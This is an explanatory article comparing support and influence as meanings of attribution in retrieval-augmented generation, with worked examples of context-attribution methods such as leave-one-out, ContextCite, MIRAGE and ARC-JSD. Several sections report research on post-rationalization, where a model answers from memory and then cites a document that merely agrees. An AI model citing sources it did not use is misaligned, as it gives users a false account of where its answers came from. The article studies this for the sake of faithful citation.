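# Do context-attribution scores in retrieval-augmented generation measure support or influence?

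## What can it mean to say that an answer comes from a retrieved passage?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever searches a collection of documents, such as web pages, a company's files or an encyclopedia, for the few passages that best match a user's question. A large language model then receives those passages in its prompt along with the question and writes an answer. Chat assistants that search the web before they reply work this way.

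The term RAG comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, who combined a text-generating model called BART with a retriever over Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks. Language models at the time already held much factual knowledge in their weights, but people couldn't easily revise it or see what a given prediction was based on, and the models sometimes made things up. People can read and replace a collection of passages, but a model that retrieves them still has parametric knowledge, which is what it can state without any context. On Natural Questions, a standard test, the system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. When it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on one particular document to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* but on no particular document to finish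 it. BART alone completed the title when given "The Sun". A RAG answer can therefore draw on both the passages and the weights, even within the same phrase.

Users want to know where an answer comes from partly because the answers are so often faulty. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union study, 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. According to Journalism.co.uk's article *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue and 31% had serious sourcing problems. The error rate may have changed since then, but a reader who doubts an answer still needs something to check it against.

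A standard RAG system needs some further mechanism before it can identify the documents behind its answer, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers on generating text with references. The terms for such mechanisms are inconsistent. In 75% of the papers the aim is to cite evidence, in 62% to attribute text to it and in 13% to quote it, with some papers doing more than one. "Attribution" causes the most confusion because it has two meanings, and the same passage can qualify under one but not the other. An answer can be attributed to a passage because the passage backs it up (support) or because the passage helped produce it (influence). Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive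 attribution.

### Support

The standard test for support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement *s* is attributable to a passage, or set of passages, *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence.

In their running example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. The statement being tested is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph doesn't give his age, but the statement passes because a hearer who subtracts one date from the other will agree that, according to the paragraph, he was 25.

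The statement has to be complete before anyone can test it. "He was 25 years old" is incomplete because a hearer cannot tell who "he" is or which moment the sentence refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore evaluate the full meaning that a sentence has in its conversation, which linguists call its explicature. They do not check whether the passage itself is true. If Wikipedia had the wrong date of birth, the wrong age would still be attributable to it, so establishing whether the age is true requires judging the quality of the source separately.

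Even so, the test leaves room for disagreement. In one of their examples, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. How much background knowledge a hearer may use is a matter of judgement, and people's knowledge differs.

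Worledge and colleagues turn the idea into functions that they call evaluators. A corroborative evaluator takes a source and a stretch of the answer, and returns 1 if the source corroborates that stretch and 0 if it does not. They give three common versions:

- **Exact match** returns 1 if the words of the statement occur word for word in the source.
- **Valid paraphrase** returns 1 if the statement, written out as a declarative sentence, rewrites something in the source and keeps the conditions under which it is true.
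- **Textual entailment** returns 1 if the statement, read in the context of the question and the rest of the answer, logically follows from the source.

Harrison's age passes only the entailment test. Exact match also accepts too much when the matching text is short, because a single name can appear in a passage about something else. Entailment comes closest to what a reader means by support, and most systems that look for corroboration are designed to test for it. Human annotators or an entailment checker make the judgement. An entailment checker is a separate model built for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another.

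All of these definitions depend only on the statement and the source, not on a language model. Worledge and colleagues therefore point out that if another model produced the same output, the same set of supporting sources would still apply.

### Influence

Influence depends on how a language model produces text. It generates text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) shows that the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits "Hello world!" into three tokens: "Hello", " world" with its leading space, and the exclamation mark. Google's *Introduction to Large Language Models* defines a language model as something that estimates the probability of a token, or a sequence of tokens, occurring within a longer sequence. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the passages, the question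 and the answer so far. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of these next-token probabilities. If *C* is the context (the retrieved passages), *Q* the question and *R* an answer made of the tokens *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, then

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

Products of many such numbers get very small, so researchers usually work with the logarithm, the log-probability. *C* is on the right-hand side, which matters for influence because changing the passages may change the probability of the same words.

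Worledge and colleagues defined their contributive evaluator for documents in a model's training data, not for retrieved passages. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for how important a document was to a particular model's output, based on a comparison with a counterfactual model trained without that document. One version compares the two models' loss, a measure of how badly each predicts the output, and others compare what the two models would write. For material in the prompt, they suggested in an appendix a different counterfactual, which is the output the model would have produced without the source in its context.

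In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) built on that comparison. They adopted the terms contributive and corroborative, and studied the contributive kind. They defined context attribution as scoring each source in the context by its importance to generating the response. A source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or even a word, though they mostly used sentences. The scores can explain the whole response or a statement, which is any unbroken run of tokens in it. To measure importance, they used ablation, which means removing some sources from the context, keeping the response fixed, and having the model compute its probability again. A source is important if removing it makes the original words much less probable. Ablation takes far less compute than retraining a model without a document, and ContextCite estimates the scores from a modest number of random removals.

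This calculation measures only how a source's content affects the model's probabilities, not whether the statement follows from the source. Because those probabilities are specific to one model, influence depends on the model as well as the source, whereas support is a relation between a source and a statement.

### One answer, two documents

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives a small example that separates support from influence. Asked "What is the capital of Germany?", a model answers Berlin and cites two documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and Document 2 states that Berlin has the best night-life. Treating influence and support as separate questions gives four possibilities.

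| Document | Support? | Influence? | How this can come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the capital) | Yes | Yes | The model takes the answer from the document. |
| 1 (the capital) | Yes | No | The model would have written "Berlin" anyway, and the document happens to agree. |
| 2 (night-life) | No | Yes | The word "Berlin" in the document makes the model more likely to write "Berlin". |
| 2 (night-life) | No | No | The document sits in the prompt and makes no difference. |

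How much a passage influences an answer depends on the model. Suppose a large model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with Document 1 in its prompt and 0.98 without it, while a small model drops from 0.99 to 0.40. Document 1 supports the answer equally well in both cases, but only the small model's high probability depends on it.

Both models would print the same sentence and cite Document 1, and an entailment checker would approve both answers. The large model may be doing what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, which is answering from parametric knowledge and then citing a document that fits. They suspect that the search for a fitting document can be shallow token matching, in which case the model may cite the night-life document too.

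They want a citation to meet a stricter standard, which they call faithfulness. A citation that links a statement *s* to a document *a* is faithful if

1. *a* is among the documents that the system retrieved as context,
2. *a* supports *s*, and
3. *a* had a causal impact on *s*.

The definition requires both support and influence. Other researchers call an answer "faithful" when the cited document supports it, whether or not the document influenced it.

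The third condition is the hard one to define, and Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat abstract. They add two testable consequences. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it in another way. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. Their own experiment, which inserted the answer's words into other documents, tested the second consequence.

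Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, worked along the lines of the first. They took a value, typically a date, that occurred in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had relied on the passages; if it repeated the original, it had relied on its memory. Across six open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters, the share of cases that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. All six answered the same questions with the same retrieval method, so the spread is consistent with influence varying by model.

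The percentages are less reliable because they can depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized model, the share was 4.6% when the gap was two to five years and 16.3% when it was more than a century. A model may use a passage and still reject a very implausible date in it.

Another of their results shows that "causal impact" is ambiguous. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet in 191 of those it followed the edited passage and gave the false value. Whether the passages had a causal impact on the original answer therefore depends on whether one tests this by removing them or by editing them. Context-attribution scores are based on removing passages.

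### Why researchers want different things

Those who want attribution to mean influence worry about misplaced trust. Wallat and colleagues argue that in fields such as law and medicine, where the documents are so complex that checking a statement against them may take an expert, people need to know that the model used the documents it cites, because a document can support a statement that the model did not draw from it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from its training data and cites a document that happens to confirm it. An entailment checker answers "Could this source support the claim?", but van Dort and Heuss want to answer "Did this source cause the claim?" The finished text is not enough to answer the second question, since a model can write identical words either way, so they conclude that one has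 to examine the model's internal workings. Ablation is less invasive, as it compares the model's behaviour on two different prompts.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues have a more practical reason. Suppose a model misinterprets a fact in the context and writes something false. A search for support may find nothing, because no passage backs the false statement. A search for influence should find the sentence the model misinterpreted, and someone can then correct the answer. In this case, the most useful thing the method could find is a passage that influenced the answer without supporting it, even though that looks like a defect to the reader.

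Abbas and colleagues go further and hold that a passage lacks confirmatory power if it agrees with a claim but did not produce it. That seems too strong. A reader who opens Document 1 and finds Germany's capital named there has equally good reason to believe the answer whether or not the model used the document. Influence matters more to readers who do not open the document and treat the citation as evidence of how the system works. They will expect the answer to change when the document does, but if the citation is post-rationalized, the answer may stay the same.

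Those who want attribution to mean support have in mind the reader who opens the document. Rashkin and colleagues want users and system designers to be able to see how far the sources support what a system tells them. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, start from a user who gets a good answer with incomplete evidence and must then search for more sources or discard the answer. They conclude that a model should cite the relevant documents even when it already has the information in its parametric knowledge, since the citation is meant to help a reader who may not have that information.

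The two aims conflict in their own example. Someone asks when there was a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. Buchmann and Gurevych count the evidence as complete only if the model cites both, because a reader needs the first to know that the capital is Kinshasa. But almost any large model can name the capital without the first document. Removing that document may therefore leave the probability of the date unchanged, so a method that measures influence would give the document a score near zero.

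## How are context-attribution scores computed?

The question about the coup in Kinshasa is small enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the prompt holds the report of the coup and the document that names the capital, the model answers "28 March 2004", and ablation gives these (invented) probabilities for that answer:

| Documents in the prompt | Probability of "28 March 2004" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
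| Coup report only | 0.80 |
| Capital document only | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Many context-attribution methods reduce a table like this to one number for each source. Two sources give four rows, and each additional source doubles the number of rows, so a context of 98 sentences, each treated as a source, would need more than 10²⁹ rows. Methods that remove sources differ mainly in which rows they measure and how they handle the rest.

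Most answers contain more than one statement. To score a statement that runs from token *r*ᵢ to token *r*ⱼ, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the probability

$$p(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

The model computes the probability of the statement given everything before it in the answer, even when the documents that earlier text drew on have been removed.

### Removing one source at a time

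The leave-one-out score needs only the full context and the contexts with a single source missing. If *s* is the statement, *A* the answer so far and *d* a source, then

$$\text{LOO}(d) = \log p(s \mid C, Q, A) - \log p(s \mid C \setminus \{d\}, Q, A),$$

where *C* ∖ {*d*} is the context without *d*. With natural logarithms, the coup report scores log 0.90 − log 0.10 = 2.20 and the capital document scores log 0.90 − log 0.80 = 0.12. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so these scores mean that the coup report made the date 9 times as probable and the capital document made it 1.125 times as probable. A score of zero means that the removal changed nothing, and a negative score means that the model was more likely to write the statement without the source.

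Deleting text can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence changes "He" from Charlie to John, so that sentence's score includes the effect of changing the last sentence's meaning. Some methods instead keep the text but stop the model from attending to it, so "without the source" doesn't mean quite the same thing in every method.

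The bigger drawback is the amount of computation. Scoring a context with *n* sources takes *n* + 1 runs of the model, one with every source in place and one for each source removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted an average of 166 sentences per context in TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 872 in the longest. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce the computation.

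One of them reuses earlier calculations and is exact in principle. When a language model reads a text, its calculations for each token depend only on the tokens before it. Removing the fiftieth sentence doesn't change the calculations for the first 49, so AttriBoT stores and reuses them. This halves the work in theory, but in practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast, and the scores hardly changed.

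Approximations save more computation. AttriBoT can first score whole paragraphs by removing each in turn, keep the few with the highest scores (perhaps two of ten), and then score single sentences by removing them from that shortened context. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two for the Llama 3.1 70B model on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document.

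AttriBoT can also use a smaller model from the same family to compute the probabilities of the large model's answer. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Combining several shortcuts can make the calculation run more than 300 times as fast, and attributing an answer then takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

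Using a small model is the riskiest of these shortcuts. If the large model can produce a fact without the passage and the small one can't, as in the Berlin example, the small model's scores will overstate how much the large one relied on the passage. A high correlation between the two models' scores over all sentences does not rule out such cases. It is safer to use the small model to select candidate sentences and the large model to score them. The 8B model's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of those with unusually high scores for the 70B model.

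### Removing random sets of sources

A leave-one-out score describes what a source adds when every other source is present. ContextCite samples the whole table instead:

1. For each source, toss a fair coin to decide whether it stays. Write the result as a vector *v*, with a 1 for each source that stays and a 0 for each one that goes.
2. Run the model on what is left and record *f*(*v*), the probability of the original statement.
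3. Convert the probability to a logit, *g*(*v*) = log[*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))].
4. After a number of such rounds, typically 32 to 256, fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from which sources were present:

$$\hat{g}(v) = b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n.$$

5. Use the weight *w*ₖ as the score of source *k*.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the fitted formula a surrogate model because it stands in for the language model, whose behaviour is far more complicated. They use logits, which can take any value, because a linear formula can produce numbers outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability.

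In the coup example, the four probabilities 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.05 become the logits 2.20, 1.39, −2.20 and −2.94. Adding the coup report raises the logit by 4.39 if the capital document is present and by 4.33 if it is absent. If all four combinations occur equally often, the best-fitting weight is the average, 4.36. Adding the capital document raises the logit by 0.81 with the coup report and by 0.75 without it, which gives a weight of 0.78. The constant *b* is −2.96. With these values, the formula predicts probabilities of 0.899, 0.803, 0.101 and 0.049 for the four rows, which match the table almost exactly.

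The capital document does better here than under leave-one-out, where it scored 0.12 against the coup report's 2.20. Two sound methods can therefore disagree about the relative importance of two documents even when they start from the same four numbers. A logit is the logarithm of the odds. Raising a probability from 0.80 to 0.90 is a small change, but it moves the odds from 4:1 to 9:1.

ContextCite fits the formula with LASSO, a kind of regression that penalizes large weights. The penalty shrinks all the weights and sets many to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that few sources usually matter. They counted a source as relevant if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two, and typically only a handful qualified, even in long contexts. ContextCite also needs few runs because so few sources matter. In one example, Llama-3-8B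 answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from 98 sentences, two of which had nearly all the influence on the answer, and 32 random removals were enough to find them. In theory, the number of removals has to grow in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the number of sources in the context. The same runs can be used for every statement in the answer.

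ContextCite flips a fair coin to decide whether to remove each source, so each trial removes about half of them. A source's weight is its average effect across these reduced contexts, which is only an indirect measure of its effect in the full context the user's answer came from. LIME, an older method for explaining classifiers that ContextCite builds on, gives more weight to inputs that resemble the original. Cohen-Wang and colleagues weight all removals equally because they found that one linear formula often fits well whether few or many sources are removed. They expect it to fit badly when many sources contain the same information, and suggest holding back a few removals to check the fit for a given answer.

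The scores also have no fixed scale. When Llama-3-8B was asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, the highest-scoring source sentence for its answer got 1.82. For nearly the same answer from Llama-3-70B, the highest score was 7.96. When the smaller model named the party of an Australian politician, no source sentence scored above 0.04, while one sentence of a news summary had a source that scored 34.3. Statements differ in how much they depend on the context and in length, and a longer statement has more words whose probabilities can fall. The scores can rank the sources of one statement, but no single value separates the sources that a model used from those it didn't use.

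### Following gradients

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIRAGE, which produces citations rather than a score for each source. MIRAGE removes the entire context just once to find which words of the answer depend on the documents. It then uses the model's internal computations to trace those words to particular documents, so it works only for open-weight models.

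For each token *y*ᵢ of the answer, MIRAGE compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the documents, *P*ᵢ, and without them, *P*ᵢ′. It measures the gap by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$m_i = \sum_t P_i(t) \log \frac{P_i(t)}{P_i'(t)},$$

where *t* runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the documents make no difference and large if they make some token much more probable than it would otherwise be. A token counts as context-sensitive if its *m*ᵢ reaches a threshold. Qi and colleagues either set the threshold with the help of human annotations or use the mean of the answer's values plus one standard deviation. For a four-token answer with (invented) divergences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 3.0, the threshold would be about 2.1 and only the last token would pass. Because this second threshold is relative, a token can pass simply by depending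 on the documents more than the rest of the answer does.

MIRAGE then asks the model to continue the same answer without the documents and notes which token it would have written instead. In the example that Qi and colleagues use as an illustration, the model wrote "smaller" but would have written "PC" without the documents. Call the alternative *y*ᵢ*. With the documents back in the prompt, MIRAGE gives each context token *c*ⱼ the score

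$$a_{ij} = \left\lVert \nabla_{c_j} \big( p(y_i) - p(y_i^{*}) \big) \right\rVert_2 .$$

A model represents each token as a list of numbers. The gradient ∇ measures how fast the model's preference for "smaller" over "PC" changes as the numbers for *c*ⱼ change, and the bars combine those rates into a single length. In the example, the word "few" in the first document had a high score.

Finally, MIRAGE keeps either the three highest-scoring context tokens or the top 5%, and cites every document that contains one of them. For a whole sentence, it cites all the documents found for the sentence's context-sensitive tokens. The calculation takes two ordinary runs of the model, plus one backward run per context-sensitive token to compute the gradients.

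A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a token, which may differ from the effect of deleting it. Unlike the effect of deletion, a gradient's length is never negative, so a token that pushed the model towards "PC" could score as high as one that pushed it towards "smaller". One selected token is enough to earn a citation, so a long document has more chances to be cited than a short one.

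### Comparing whole distributions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, went back to removing one sentence at a time but changed what they measured. Leave-one-out looks only at the probability of the words in the answer. Their method, ARC-JSD, compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token, at every position in the answer, and adds up the differences:

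$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{j} \text{JSD}\big(P_j \,\|\, P_j^{-d}\big).$$

Here *P*ⱼ is the distribution over the token at position *j* with the full context, and *P*ⱼ⁻ᵈ is the distribution without sentence *d*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. Li and colleagues prefer it to plain KL divergence, which grows without limit when a token that was likely before the removal becomes almost impossible after it. JSD always lies between 0 and 1 bit.

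Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, and removing a sentence lowers the probability of the token in the answer from 0.90 to 0.10. The JSD is 0.53 bits and the leave-one-out score is 2.20. If removing the sentence instead raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, the JSD would still be 0.53 bits, but the leave-one-out score would be −2.20. ARC-JSD can therefore give a high score to a sentence that made the answer less likely. It can also give a high score to a sentence that doesn't affect the answer's probability. If the token in the answer has a probability of 0.60 with and without the sentence, but removing the sentence moves the other 0.40 from one alternative token to another, the leave-one-out score is zero and the JSD is 0.40 bits.

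ARC-JSD keeps a separate value for each position, so it can show which words account for a score. When Qwen2-1.5B wrote "A mosquito has two wings", the word "two" contributed the most. In an answer about who founded a shipbuilding company, pieces of the founders' names stood out.

Li and colleagues suggest flagging an answer as having little evidence if no context sentence scores at least 0.02 bits, instead of crediting the least irrelevant one. A plain ranking lacks this useful option, but because the score is summed over positions in the answer, a long answer can reach the threshold more easily than a short one. Like leave-one-out, ARC-JSD needs one run per context sentence. Li and colleagues report that it is up to three times as fast as the methods they compared it with, but ContextCite with 32 removals needs fewer runs once a context has more than 32 sentences.

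### Estimating the effect of a removal without performing it

A language model already computes something that looks like attribution. Its attention heads, of which it may have hundreds, assign weights to the earlier tokens each time it produces a new one. Averaging those weights over all heads is an unreliable guide to influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the average came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B and did badly for another small model, Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reasoned that some heads are more informative than others and that a method could learn which. Their method, AT2, scores a source by

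$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_h \theta_h \, \text{Attn}_h(d),$$

where Attn*ₕ*(*d*) is the attention that head *h* pays to the source while the model writes the statement and *θₕ* is how far to trust that head. To learn the coefficients, they performed 32 random removals on each of 2,000 training examples and looked for the values that best predicted the results. A new answer then needs no removals at all, and scoring it takes less than half as long as one run of the model. AT2 thus estimates the same thing as ContextCite, namely the effect of random removals, and did about as well in their tests as a surrogate model fitted separately to each answer.

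In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues estimate the leave-one-out values themselves. They give each source a variable that gradually weakens the model's attention to it, from 0 (kept) to 1 (removed). The log-probability of the answer is then a smooth function of these variables, and each leave-one-out value is the function's value with one variable at 1 and the others at 0. They approximate the function with a Taylor series, a sum of terms based on its slope, curvature and so on at the starting point. They calculate the slope for every source exactly and estimate the later terms by changing all the variables at once in random proportions. For the few sources with the largest expected errors, they measure the leave-one-out value directly by removing the source.

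If the later terms shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability, the number of evaluations needed for an error of size *ε* grows as √log(1/*ε*)/*ε* and doesn't depend on the length of the context. They also proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this rate. So far, the evidence that real models are stable is limited to one question to Llama-3.2-1B with 12 short passages, one of which states that a certain coating turns blue when heated. They handled that passage exactly and sketched the other 11, and the first four orders of terms shrank. They note that removing each passage in turn may be faster when there are so few.

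*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a method for attributing single words such as names and years, instead estimates Shapley values. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings: each player gets the average of what they add to every possible group of the other players. Here the players are the context tokens, and a group counts as winning if a simple predictor, restricted to that group, returns the token that the language model wrote. The predictor, which is used in place of the language model's own prediction, finds where in the context the preceding words most resemble the question and the answer so far, and returns the token that comes next there.

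Adding a token can turn a loss into a win only if that token is identical to the one in the answer. In the George Harrison example, the only part of the two dates that could receive credit for his age, 25, is the "25" in "25 February 1943", which is just the day of the month he was born.

### How researchers test the scores

Nobody has a list of the true influences against which to check a method, so researchers check whether its scores predict what happens when they remove sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests. The top-*k* log-probability drop removes the *k* sources with the highest scores, all at once, and measures how far the log-probability of the statement falls:

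$$\log p(s \mid C, Q, A) - \log p(s \mid C \setminus \text{top-}k, Q, A).$$

A larger drop means a better method. In the coup example with *k* = 1, a method that ranks the coup report first scores 2.20, and one that ranks the capital document first scores 0.12. No method can beat leave-one-out when *k* is 1, because leave-one-out by definition picks the source whose removal causes the largest drop. Another method can beat it when *k* is larger, because the sources that cause the largest drops when removed individually may not cause the largest drop when removed together.

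The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores and not only the highest. It removes random sets of sources, records the probability *f*(*v*) of the statement each time, and compares it with a prediction, which is the sum of the scores of the sources that stayed:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\ \{\textstyle\sum_k \tau_k v_{1k}, \dots, \sum_k \tau_k v_{mk}\}\Big).$$

*τ*ₖ is the score of source *k*, and *ρ* is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists are in the same order. With ContextCite's weights, the predictions for the four rows of the coup table are 5.14, 4.36, 0.78 and 0. They are in the same order as the probabilities, so the LDS is 1. The leave-one-out scores also give an LDS of 1, as would scores of 2 and 1, because the LDS depends only on order.

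ContextCite did well on both tests when Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried it on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering questions about one article, questions about several documents, and news summaries. With only 32 removals, it matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, a gradient method and a measure of each source's similarity to the statement. This is good evidence that its scores capture influence. The LDS result is less surprising than the other, because ContextCite chooses its weights to predict the results of random removals and the LDS checks those predictions on new removals. The LDS was lower when the sources were single words instead of sentences, perhaps because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

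A method can identify influential sentences fairly well without measuring any effect on the model. Xiao and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences from news articles that Llama-3 had summarised. The log-probability of the summary fell by 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 removals, 1.01 for TokenShapley, 0.88 for ContextCite with 8 removals and 0.46 for a measure of similarity in meaning. TokenShapley only matches tokens in similar surroundings, yet the sentences it chose had more influence than those chosen by ContextCite with 8 removals. At least in summaries, the sentences that share words with the answer are often the ones that influence it.

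Neither test takes support into account. In the coup example, a reader needs both documents to check the answer, so scoring by support would give them equal scores, say 1 each. The predictions for the four rows would then be 2, 1, 1 and 0, which tie the second and third rows and lower the LDS to 0.95. These scores judge support correctly but do worse than the leave-one-out scores, because they don't reflect that one document moved the probability much more than the other. The top-*k* drop can penalise support-based scores more. If the night-life document did more than any other to make a model write "Berlin", a method has to rank it first to get the best result.

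### What goes into the formulas

All these methods start from the answer the model wrote and condition each token on the ones before it. Support depends on what a statement means, so a source that supports "28 March 2004" equally supports "March 28, 2004". But a leave-one-out score or a ContextCite weight depends on the probability of one exact sequence of tokens, and a source that makes the model prefer the other date format can lower that probability. ARC-JSD also uses the probabilities of alternative tokens, but it treats them as different even when they mean the same thing.

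A source's content affects its score only through its effect on these numbers or, for TokenShapley, through matching tokens. Suppose the coup report had said that rumours of a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004 were false, and the model had misread it and given the date anyway. If the four probabilities were unchanged, the report would still have a leave-one-out score of 2.20 and a ContextCite weight of 4.36, even though it would contradict the answer.

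## Why can a passage that does not support the answer score high?

Suppose someone asks a RAG system "Who founded the Larkhill Observatory?" and the system answers "It was founded by Mary Okafor." (The observatory, the person and the numbers are invented.) The only relevant passage in the prompt states that Okafor lectured at Larkhill. It doesn't mention a founder, so it doesn't support the answer. The table gives the probability of three words of the answer, each computed given the words before it. The last column gives the probabilities with a different passage, which states that Okafor founded the observatory.

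| Word | Without the passage | With the lecture passage | With the founding passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "founded" | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "Mary" | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| "Okafor" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A leave-one-out score adds up the rises in log-probability. For the lecture passage that is

$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.002} + \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \ln 300 + \ln 19 \approx 8.65,$$

and all of it comes from the name. The founding passage scores ln 450 + ln 19.8, or about 9.09. The scores differ by 5%, yet only one of the passages entails the answer. A user wouldn't see both scores anyway. With only the lecture passage in the prompt, it comes top of the ranking at 8.65, and there is nothing to compare that number with.

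The two passages differ in that one has "founded" where the other has "lectured". The question already contains "founded", so the model was almost certain to write that word with either passage or with none. The word therefore adds nothing to either passage's score, even though it is the part of the answer that only one passage supports.

Other formulas separate the passages somewhat better. If the statement is just the name, its logit rises by 9.5 with the lecture passage and by 11.3 with the founding passage, so ContextCite would show a wider gap. ARC-JSD would give 1.10 bits for the lecture passage and 1.56 for the founding passage, if one treats each position as a choice between the word in the table and everything else. The gaps are wider only because the model is more certain of the name with the founding passage. Both passages would still score far higher than a passage about something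 else, and the lecture passage's score would be more than fifty times the 0.02-bit minimum that Li and colleagues suggest.

### Copying from the prompt

Why would a passage about lectures raise the probability of "Mary Okafor" so much? Part of the answer is that language models readily repeat what is in their prompts, and researchers have traced some of this to particular attention heads. The best-known kind is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. An induction head does two things there:

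1. It attends back to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching).
2. It raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

In the small models where Olsson and colleagues first found induction heads, the mechanism takes two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each token some information about the token before it. The second, the induction head itself, uses that information to find the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more probable. The test that defines induction heads uses random tokens, so the meaning of the text can't be producing the effect.

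This fits the second half of the name in the Larkhill example. Once the answer has reached "Mary", an induction head attends to whatever followed "Mary" in the passage and raises the probability of "Okafor". This step works the same way whether the passage goes on to say "lectured" or "founded".

How much induction heads matter in large models is less certain. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence that these heads account for most of the benefit that small attention-only models get from earlier text, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Large models do contain induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B gave an average weight of at least 0.3 to the tokens that prefix matching would pick out, and some gave as much as 0.98.

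Induction doesn't explain "Mary", because the word before it in the answer is "by", and the passage need not contain "by Mary". A looser effect, contextual entrainment, can explain it. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), who named the effect in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a token becomes more probable simply because it has appeared in the prompt. They gave models sentences to complete, such as "Greece is located on the continent of", with other text in front. "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia", and so did the single word "Asia". A random word such as "Promotion" also raised the probability of "Promotion". These tokens typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and a mention could multiply those by 10 to 100.

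Making a token 10 to 100 times more probable adds 2.3 to 4.6 to a leave-one-out score. That is a large effect for a bare mention, but it counts only if the model writes the token, and most of these tokens stayed improbable even after the increase. A mention matters more when something else also favours the word, as in the Larkhill example, where the question calls for a person's name and the passage contains only one.

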